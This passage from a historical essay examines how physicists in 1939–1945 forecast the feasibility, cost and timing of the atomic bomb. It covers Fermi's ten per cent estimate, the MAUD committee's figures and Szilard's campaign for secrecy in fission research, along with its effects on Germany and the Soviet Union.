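Even 2.5 is not obviously enough, because uranium also absorbs many neutrons without splitting. What matters is how many new neutrons appear for each one that uranium absorbs. Anderson, Fermi and Szilard (1939), in *Neutron production and absorption in uranium*, measured this by putting cans of uranium oxide in a tank of manganese solution with a neutron source. Manganese becomes radioactive when it absorbs neutrons, so its activity gives a count. For every 100 neutrons from the source, the uranium absorbed about 50,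 and yet the solution became 10% more active than it did without uranium. The sum goes like this:

Neutrons absorbed: 110 in the solution + 50 in the uranium = 160

Neutrons from fission: 160 − 100 from the source = 60

New neutrons for each one absorbed: 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2

They thought the real figure might be 1.5, because the uranium had also captured some neutrons before they slowed down. The modern value is about 1.3, so for k to reach 1, roughly three out of every four neutrons have to slow down and then be absorbed by uranium. Only about one in four can be absorbed by the moderator, escape through the surface of the pile or be captured before slowing down.

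For a time in 1939 Fermi was too optimistic. He and Szilard thought uranium and ordinary water could sustain a chain reaction, until George Placzek, a visiting physicist, pointed out that using less water to reduce its absorption of neutrons would make the uranium capture more of them before they slowed. With natural uranium and ordinary water, k cannot reach 1. Szilard later wrote in a memorandum, *Disclosures of July 1939* (1943), that by June they were convinced k could come very close to 1 but doubted that it could get there.

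In July 1939 Szilard became hopeful about graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water. But in October he told the government, in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (Szilard, 1939), that nobody could forecast "with any degree of assurance" whether a pile with about 100 tons of graphite would work. Measurements in the spring of 1940 made success look more likely. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Pegram still wrote that August that the chain reaction was not definitely proven, though it was even further from being disproven.

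Fermi's first test pile, in 1941, gave a k of 0.87, so a chain reaction in a pile built that way would have died out however large the pile was. Purer materials and better arrangements brought k above 1 only in the summer of 1942. The reactor that ran that December reached a k of 1.0006.

### Was ten per cent too low?

Yudkowsky argues in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* that Fermi had no physical reason to go as low as ten per cent. Chain reactions were "the default projection from what was already known", and ruling them out would have required some new fact of physics. The lack of a demonstration wasn't evidence against them, because nobody would have expected one by then even if they were possible. Yudkowsky suspects that Fermi was playing the sober senior scientist, and that he would have said one per cent if he had seen Rabi's reply coming.

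Several readers defended Fermi. One argued, like Rutherford in his letter to Smithells, from the fact that the earth still exists. If chain reactions were possible, this reader reasoned, one might expect them to happen either everywhere or only in elements too unstable to survive. A material that can lie in the ground for billions of years and still react when somebody piles it up has to fall in a narrow range. Yudkowsky answered that anything that reacts easily would have done so long ago, so some of what is left should fall just short of reacting and need only a little help from engineers.

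Chain reactions have also occurred naturally. In 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had worked as nuclear reactors about two billion years ago. Uranium-235 decays faster than uranium-238, so it made up more than 3% of uranium then, enough for groundwater to serve as the moderator. The reactors ran on and off for hundreds of thousands of years without exploding. Chain reactions did happen in ordinary rock and did not destroy it, so the argument from the earth's survival fails, though Fermi couldn't have known this in 1939.

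But Oklo also supports the point about the narrow range. The mixture of uranium and water that worked there two billion years ago failed when Fermi and Szilard tried it at Columbia. In another billion years uranium-235 will be down to about 0.3%, and no moderator will make a reactor run on natural uranium, because the uranium will release less than one neutron for each one it absorbs. The margin in the 1940s was small enough to mislead good physicists. Ord reports that the British and German teams both mismeasured graphite and dropped it. The Soviet team considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, and wrongly concluded that no reactor could run on natural uranium.

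Yudkowsky objected that the Manhattan Project had found two separate routes to a bomb, uranium-235 and plutonium, which did not look like a narrow success. Another reader replied that both routes depend on uranium-235, since the reactors that made the plutonium ran on it, and that no other isotope found in nature in any quantity will sustain a chain reaction. Yudkowsky was surprised, and conceded that if this was true, Fermi may have been right to say ten per cent. The reader's claim is correct, but Yudkowsky's retellings of 2017 and 2025 again treat the figure as a plain mistake.

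Still, we know both the narrow range and the success only in hindsight. In January 1939 nobody knew that uranium-235 was the isotope responsible. Fermi knew that uranium split and that the pieces had too many neutrons. The pieces could shed the surplus by emitting neutrons or by turning neutrons into protons through radioactive decay, and in fact they do both. Szilard had good reason to expect at least a few free neutrons, so if Fermi's ten per cent referred to those, it was too low.

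Ten per cent looks pessimistic but defensible as the odds of a working chain reaction. Yudkowsky warns in the same essay against multiplying together the odds of everything that has to go right while ignoring the alternatives. In this case, heavy water also works as a moderator, and a physicist who could enrich uranium would not need such a good one. On the other hand, Szilard had spent five years looking for a suitable element and had just given up. The outcome can't settle whether the estimate was reasonable, because things with a ten per cent chance happen one time in ten. Rabi's reply doesn't depend on the answer, because ten per cent was plenty to justify an experiment, which Fermi did.

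### From 44 tons to "a pound or two"

Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie, made the first published estimate of a critical mass in May 1939. He put it at 44 tons, or 13 tons if the uranium was surrounded by a shell that reflected neutrons back. Ord describes these as figures for pure uranium-235. That is probably a slip, because according to Weart nobody had then seriously considered separating a substantial quantity of it. People imagined a bomb as many tons of natural uranium.

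Fermi, Bohr and the Paris group all thought an atomic bomb was many years away, if it ever came. They had in mind a bomb made of natural uranium, which will not explode in any quantity, and Weart notes that they were entirely correct about that bomb.

Bohr worked out in early 1939 that the rare isotope was the one that slow neutrons split, but he did not think anybody could separate enough of it. He said it could never be done "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory". When he later saw the Manhattan Project, he joked that he had been right. By Ord's figures, the project took up 0.4% of the American economy at its peak and 0.2% of the workforce, so it did need an enormous industry, as Bohr had expected, but that did not rule it out.

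Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, made the estimate that changed minds. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* explains that Peierls had published a formula in 1939 for the critical mass of a pure isotope, using fast neutrons, but had put no numbers into it because the data were too rough. Around February 1940, Frisch asked him what would happen with a large sample of pure uranium-235. They put numbers into the formula and got "something like a pound or two".

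The true figure is tens of kilograms. Frisch and Peierls's estimate was too low because they assumed that fast neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than they do. But they were right that the amount was in kilograms, which meant an aircraft could carry the bomb. Their memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD committee on the bomb.

### Power, cost and time

The MAUD committee reported in July 1941, four years before the first test. Ord compares its estimates for a uranium-235 bomb with what happened. The outcomes in the table are for Little Boy, the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and the plants that supplied it.

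| | MAUD estimate, 1941 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in one bomb | 10 kg | about 51 kg |
| Explosive power, in tons of TNT | 3,600 | about 13,000 |
| Cost of the separation plants | $20 million | at least $870 million |
| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | about $97 million |

The MAUD committee's physics was good, but it greatly underestimated the cost. The bomb it described was too small, though its figure for the explosive power of each kilogram of uranium-235 was only about 40% too high. The plants cost more than 40 times the committee's estimate of $20 million, which was supposed to cover production of ten bombs a year. By the end of the war the American plants were producing enough for only one every two months, so for the same output they cost about 70 times what the committee had predicted.

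The Americans had started with an even poorer idea of the cost. At a government meeting in October 1939, the Hungarian physicist Edward Teller passed on the opinion of Washington fission group leader Merle Tuve that nobody could usefully spend more than $15,000 on the research for the time being. The whole programme eventually cost $1.8 billion. At the same meeting Szilard said that a uranium bomb might equal 20,000 tons of high explosive, which is almost exactly what Fat Man delivered. He was partly lucky, since he had no idea how much uranium a bomb would take.

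Forecasts of the date became fairly accurate once physicists knew what they were trying to build. In *Report of the Uranium Committee* (1941), the physicist Arthur Compton gave three to five years as an optimistic estimate for separating enough uranium-235, and it took about four. That November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) advised that explosive fission might dominate warfare within a few years. It put the uranium-235 needed at between 2 and 100 kilograms. That range included the right answer but was too wide to be much use for planning a factory.

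Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, were still uncertain about their explosive power in July 1945. A few days before the first test, code-named Trinity, they ran a betting pool on the size of the explosion. The device used plutonium and a new method of detonation that might easily have misfired, and Norman Ramsey bet on zero. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, chose 300 tons of TNT, George Kistiakowsky 1,400, Hans Bethe 8,000 and Teller 45,000. Leaving out the zero, the highest of these bets was 150 times the lowest. The explosion was equal to about 20,000 tons. Rabi won the pool with 18,000, the only number left when he arrived.

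## Szilard's secrecy campaign and who was surprised in 1945

The physicists who bet on the Trinity test had information that people outside the project could not look up. American journals had stopped printing important fission research five years earlier, largely because Szilard and a few friends had campaigned for secrecy. From then on, a physicist's chance of foreseeing the bomb depended heavily on whether he could see unpublished results.

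### The first attempt

Szilard had wanted such an arrangement since 1935. According to Weart, Szilard sent a plan that year to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford. Under the plan, dangerous results would go only to nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Szilard predicted that many people would think it premature to act "until it will be too late to take any action".

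Fission gave Szilard a reason to try again. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris about the danger of a chain reaction. He said that some physicists in New York were thinking of withholding their results, and that he would cable if they agreed to. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but said nothing about secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable. Lew Kowarski, who worked with Joliot-Curie, recalled that they assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, so they "simply published".

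The Columbia physicists found the neutrons independently. They finished writing their papers on 15 March, the day German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard, Fermi and Teller then met in Washington to decide whether to publish. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's wish. He arranged for the journal to hold the papers.

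Fermi and Szilard heard about the French publication almost immediately, and Fermi concluded that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed. The French had shown that fission releases neutrons, but nobody had yet published how many. He argued that if the Americans kept withholding their results, Joliot-Curie would have to do the same, because otherwise they could read his work without sharing theirs. They left the decision to Pegram, who took weeks to make it.

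Szilard's friends used the time to recruit supporters. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist with a close friend on the Paris team, cabled a detailed proposal. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would go to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that a bomb was feasible and that anyone could keep it secret if it was. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft and Tuve's group in Washington also promised their support, so only the French still had to agree.

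### The French refusal

Around 5 April Joliot-Curie's team replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". An American news service had reported in February that Tuve's group had seen neutrons from uranium, so the French mistakenly thought that the secret was out. Those neutrons came from the radioactive fragments some seconds after fission, and there are too few of them to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled an explanation, but Joliot-Curie still wanted "to publish now".

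The French later recalled other reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team also thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, and they wanted money to develop it, which they might not get if somebody else published first. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks they might have found the pact more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had proposed it. If so, Fermi's letter of 4 February may have hurt the plan more than anything he said against it in Washington.

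Pegram then decided to publish. Szilard recalled in *America 1938 through November 1940* that a mistake led to this decision. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, found that a physicist there, Maurice Goldhaber, knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that they had leaked. But Szilard had told Goldhaber himself, and Goldhaber had promised to keep quiet.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of the number of neutrons per fission. Badash and colleagues recount that governments heard about it within days. In Germany, the physicist Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, which held a conference on 29 April and decided to secure all the uranium in the country. Two chemists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote separately to the War Office about an explosive. When war broke out in September, Germany was the only power with a military office devoted entirely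 to fission. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson alerted the government, and by 26 April a minister was trying to obtain Belgium's uranium. The evidence that the estimate had an effect in the Soviet Union is weaker. Weart says only that the French work may have prompted Soviet physicists' letters to their Academy of Sciences.

Weart calls the failure of Szilard's plan disastrous. But the French paper that alerted Germany also helped to start the Allied effort. Thomson went on to chair the MAUD committee, whose report got the American programme moving in 1941. If the French had withheld the paper, both sides might have started later.

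### What anyone could read in 1939

A pact in April could not have hidden the basic idea, which several physicists had reached within about a week of hearing of fission. John Dunning, who led the first fission experiment at Columbia, wrote in his notebook on 26 January that secondary neutrons might make the reaction "self perpetuating". The next day he noted that his group had agreed to keep quiet. In February Oppenheimer told a colleague that a ten-centimetre cube of uranium deuteride, a compound of uranium and heavy hydrogen, "might very well blow itself to hell". But Frisch, who had helped to explain fission, did not think of a chain reaction until a colleague in Copenhagen suggested it. He then rejected the idea, reasoning that a chain reaction would already have blown up natural uranium deposits.

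The press was not far behind. On 11 February *Science News Letter*, an American weekly, told its readers to ignore any prophecy that the experiments might blow up the world. This seems to have been the first time anyone connected fission with explosives in print. At a physics meeting in Washington in late April, Bohr said that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could in theory destroy the surroundings of a laboratory for many miles. "Vision earth rocked by isotope blast", one headline ran. In May William Laurence of the *New York Times* wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole a hundred miles across. (The Hiroshima bomb destroyed about five square miles.)

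Physicists also kept publishing. In June, Siegfried Flügge in Berlin published a calculation in a German journal that a large enough mass of uranium would react completely in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. That month Peierls hesitated to publish his formula for critical mass, but he went ahead because it seemed very unlikely that ordinary uranium could sustain a chain reaction or that anyone could separate enough uranium-235.

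A newspaper reader in 1939 could therefore learn that a uranium bomb might be possible, and even which isotope it would need, but nobody could yet learn whether it was practical. Weart lists three discoveries from the spring of 1940 that bear on this, all of which physicists kept out of print: that carbon would work as a moderator, that reactors could make plutonium, and that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235.

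### The second attempt

British, French and German physicists stopped publishing on fission when the war began, but the Americans carried on. In February 1940 Szilard wrote a paper arguing that a reactor made of graphite and uranium would probably work, and he asked the *Physical Review* to delay it. He also used the paper as a threat, with Einstein writing in a letter that Szilard would publish it if the government took no interest.

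The government's uranium committee was little help. Its chairman, Lyman Briggs, at first wanted to exclude Szilard and Fermi from a meeting about their own work because the subject was secret. They attended in April, and an admiral there suggested that the physicists might censor themselves.

That spring Anderson and Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. Szilard suggested withholding the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram had come to agree with Szilard, and Fermi kept the result secret at Pegram's request. In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper arguing that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element, later named plutonium, that should itself undergo fission. In Weart's judgment, Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to hold the paper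 back.

Two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, revealed part of the secret a few weeks later. In the *Physical Review* of 15 June, they reported making neptunium, which decays into plutonium. They had not connected their work with fission, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested the publication.

By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who knew Szilard well, had arranged a subcommittee of the National Research Council and was writing to journal editors. His plan resembled the one the French had turned down. Authors would submit papers on fission to the committee, which would circulate the sensitive ones privately and publish them later with their original dates. The editors agreed to this without any government involvement, and within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled what American physicists published on fission.

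### What the secrecy achieved

In a 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Katja Grace examined Szilard's efforts. MIRI wanted to know whether he had really foreseen a dangerous technology years ahead and reduced the danger. According to MIRI's summary of her findings, *New report*, his secret patent may have been an attempt to hide the idea or to interest the military, and it did neither. A passage from her study in AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) adds that the British War Office refused to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty later agreed to. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian tells Grace he thinks that Szilard wanted attention and hoped military experts would fund his research.

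Grace gives Szilard's later efforts more credit. She thinks they probably slowed the German project, though this may not have mattered much because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. She also finds that the letter Szilard drafted and Einstein signed in August 1939 to warn President Roosevelt about the bomb led to the uranium committee, but apparently not to the later rush to build one.

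The carbon measurement is the secret most likely to have mattered. Weart says publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water instead and never got enough. Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They reconstruct the wartime measurements of neutron absorption, which physicists express as an area in millibarns, with a smaller area meaning less absorption.

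| Measurement or estimate | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Carbon, predicted by Werner Heisenberg in Germany, 1939 | 3.0 |
| Carbon, Anderson and Fermi's secret figure, 1940 | 3.0 |
| Highest value for a working pile, German calculation, 1940 | 7.8 |
| Siemens graphite, measured by Walther Bothe in Germany, 1941 | 9.2 |
| Carbon, Bothe's conclusion, 1941 | 7.5 |
| Carbon, modern value | 3.2 |
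| Siemens graphite, modern estimate | 7.7 |
| Purest graphite made for Fermi's reactor, modern estimate | 4.1 |

Bothe knew that his graphite contained impurities. To find out how many neutrons they absorbed, he burned some graphite and measured the ash, which accounted for 1.7 millibarns. He attributed the other 7.5 to carbon. But the worst impurity was boron, and much of it had escaped as vapour during the burning. Fermi had the same problem with ash that month. His figure of 3.0 for carbon was close to the truth largely by luck, and when the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942 they got 4.9.

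Publication would have told the Germans that their graphite was impure, but Wilhelm Hanle, at Göttingen, detected the boron in it within months anyway. The German army acknowledged the impurity in a February 1942 review but still rejected carbon, on the grounds that nobody could make it any purer. The Americans succeeded because they had an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. Park and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a graphite reactor, whatever its physicists believed about carbon.

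With a correct figure in 1940 and more time to act on it, the Germans might have looked harder for pure graphite. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that the firm could have supplied a small quantity that year. But the Americans wanted 250 tons for their reactor. Ord also says that Soviet physicists published accurate work on graphite in 1940, in the *Physical Review* itself, and that apparently no one noticed it in the countries that needed it.

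Keeping Turner's paper secret was less valuable against Germany than it looked. According to Ord, the Germans had the idea of a plutonium bomb by July 1940, about two months after Turner. The Soviets, whom Szilard worried about less, learned of it only in 1943, through spies.

Secrecy also kept information from people on the Allied side. British physicists, who had rejected graphite too, learned of their mistake only when the Americans told them. In 1941 Briggs filed away the MAUD report without showing it to his own scientists, and Oliphant had to fly to America to find out why nobody had replied.

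### Who was surprised in August 1945

Most of the public was surprised because of secrecy. From June 1943 the American government asked newspapers not to mention atomic energy, which they had discussed freely four years earlier. About half a million people worked on the Manhattan Project at some point, and many of them did not know they were making a bomb (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb*, 2016). Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the project until he became president in April 1945.

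Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, knew about the project and still expected the bomb to fail, so secrecy can't explain his mistake. Truman recalled in his memoirs that Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organiser of wartime science, described the bomb to them in the spring of 1945. Leahy called it the biggest fool thing they had ever done. "The bomb will never go off," he added, "and I speak as an expert in explosives." His expertise was in chemical explosives, and nothing in their history pointed to the atomic bomb.

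The German physicists had both problems. When the news from Hiroshima came, British intelligence was holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and recording them with hidden microphones. Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German nuclear project, asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium. It had not, so he concluded that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms and that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities. He and the others accepted the news only after hearing a fuller BBC bulletin at nine o'clock.

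Heisenberg told Hahn that evening that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. Hahn reminded him that he used to say 50 kilograms, which was about right. The German army's 1942 review had also given a reasonable range of 10 to 100 kilograms. Heisenberg seems not to have calculated the figure properly until after Hiroshima, when he produced a much better calculation within about a week. He also admitted that his group would not have had the courage in 1942 to ask their government for 120,000 workers.

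Heisenberg's group was surprised in 1945 mainly because its own estimates were wrong, and Allied secrecy left them uncorrected. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found almost nothing published on what the Germans had learned about the project, but they evidently did not know how far it had got. Szilard had no proof of a German bomb project in early 1939 either, but he feared one because he thought a bomb might be possible soon. Heisenberg's group had the same basic physics but thought nobody could build a bomb during the war, so they had little reason to suspect the Americans.

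Soviet physicists had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same silence. Ord reports that they realised the United States must be working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists and chemists disappeared from the journals. He dates this to 1940, which seems early, since Breit's censorship began only that June. The best-known case is from early 1942, when Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the air force, searched the journals for responses to his discovery about uranium. He found nothing on fission, and that April he wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

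By 1945 Soviet spies were reporting from inside Los Alamos, and Stalin showed no surprise when Truman told him in July that America had a powerful new weapon. Even so, the Soviet Union expanded its bomb programme immediately after Hiroshima. Ord counts the mere fact that a bomb would work among the most important secrets, because until one had worked, no government could be sure that the money would not be wasted.
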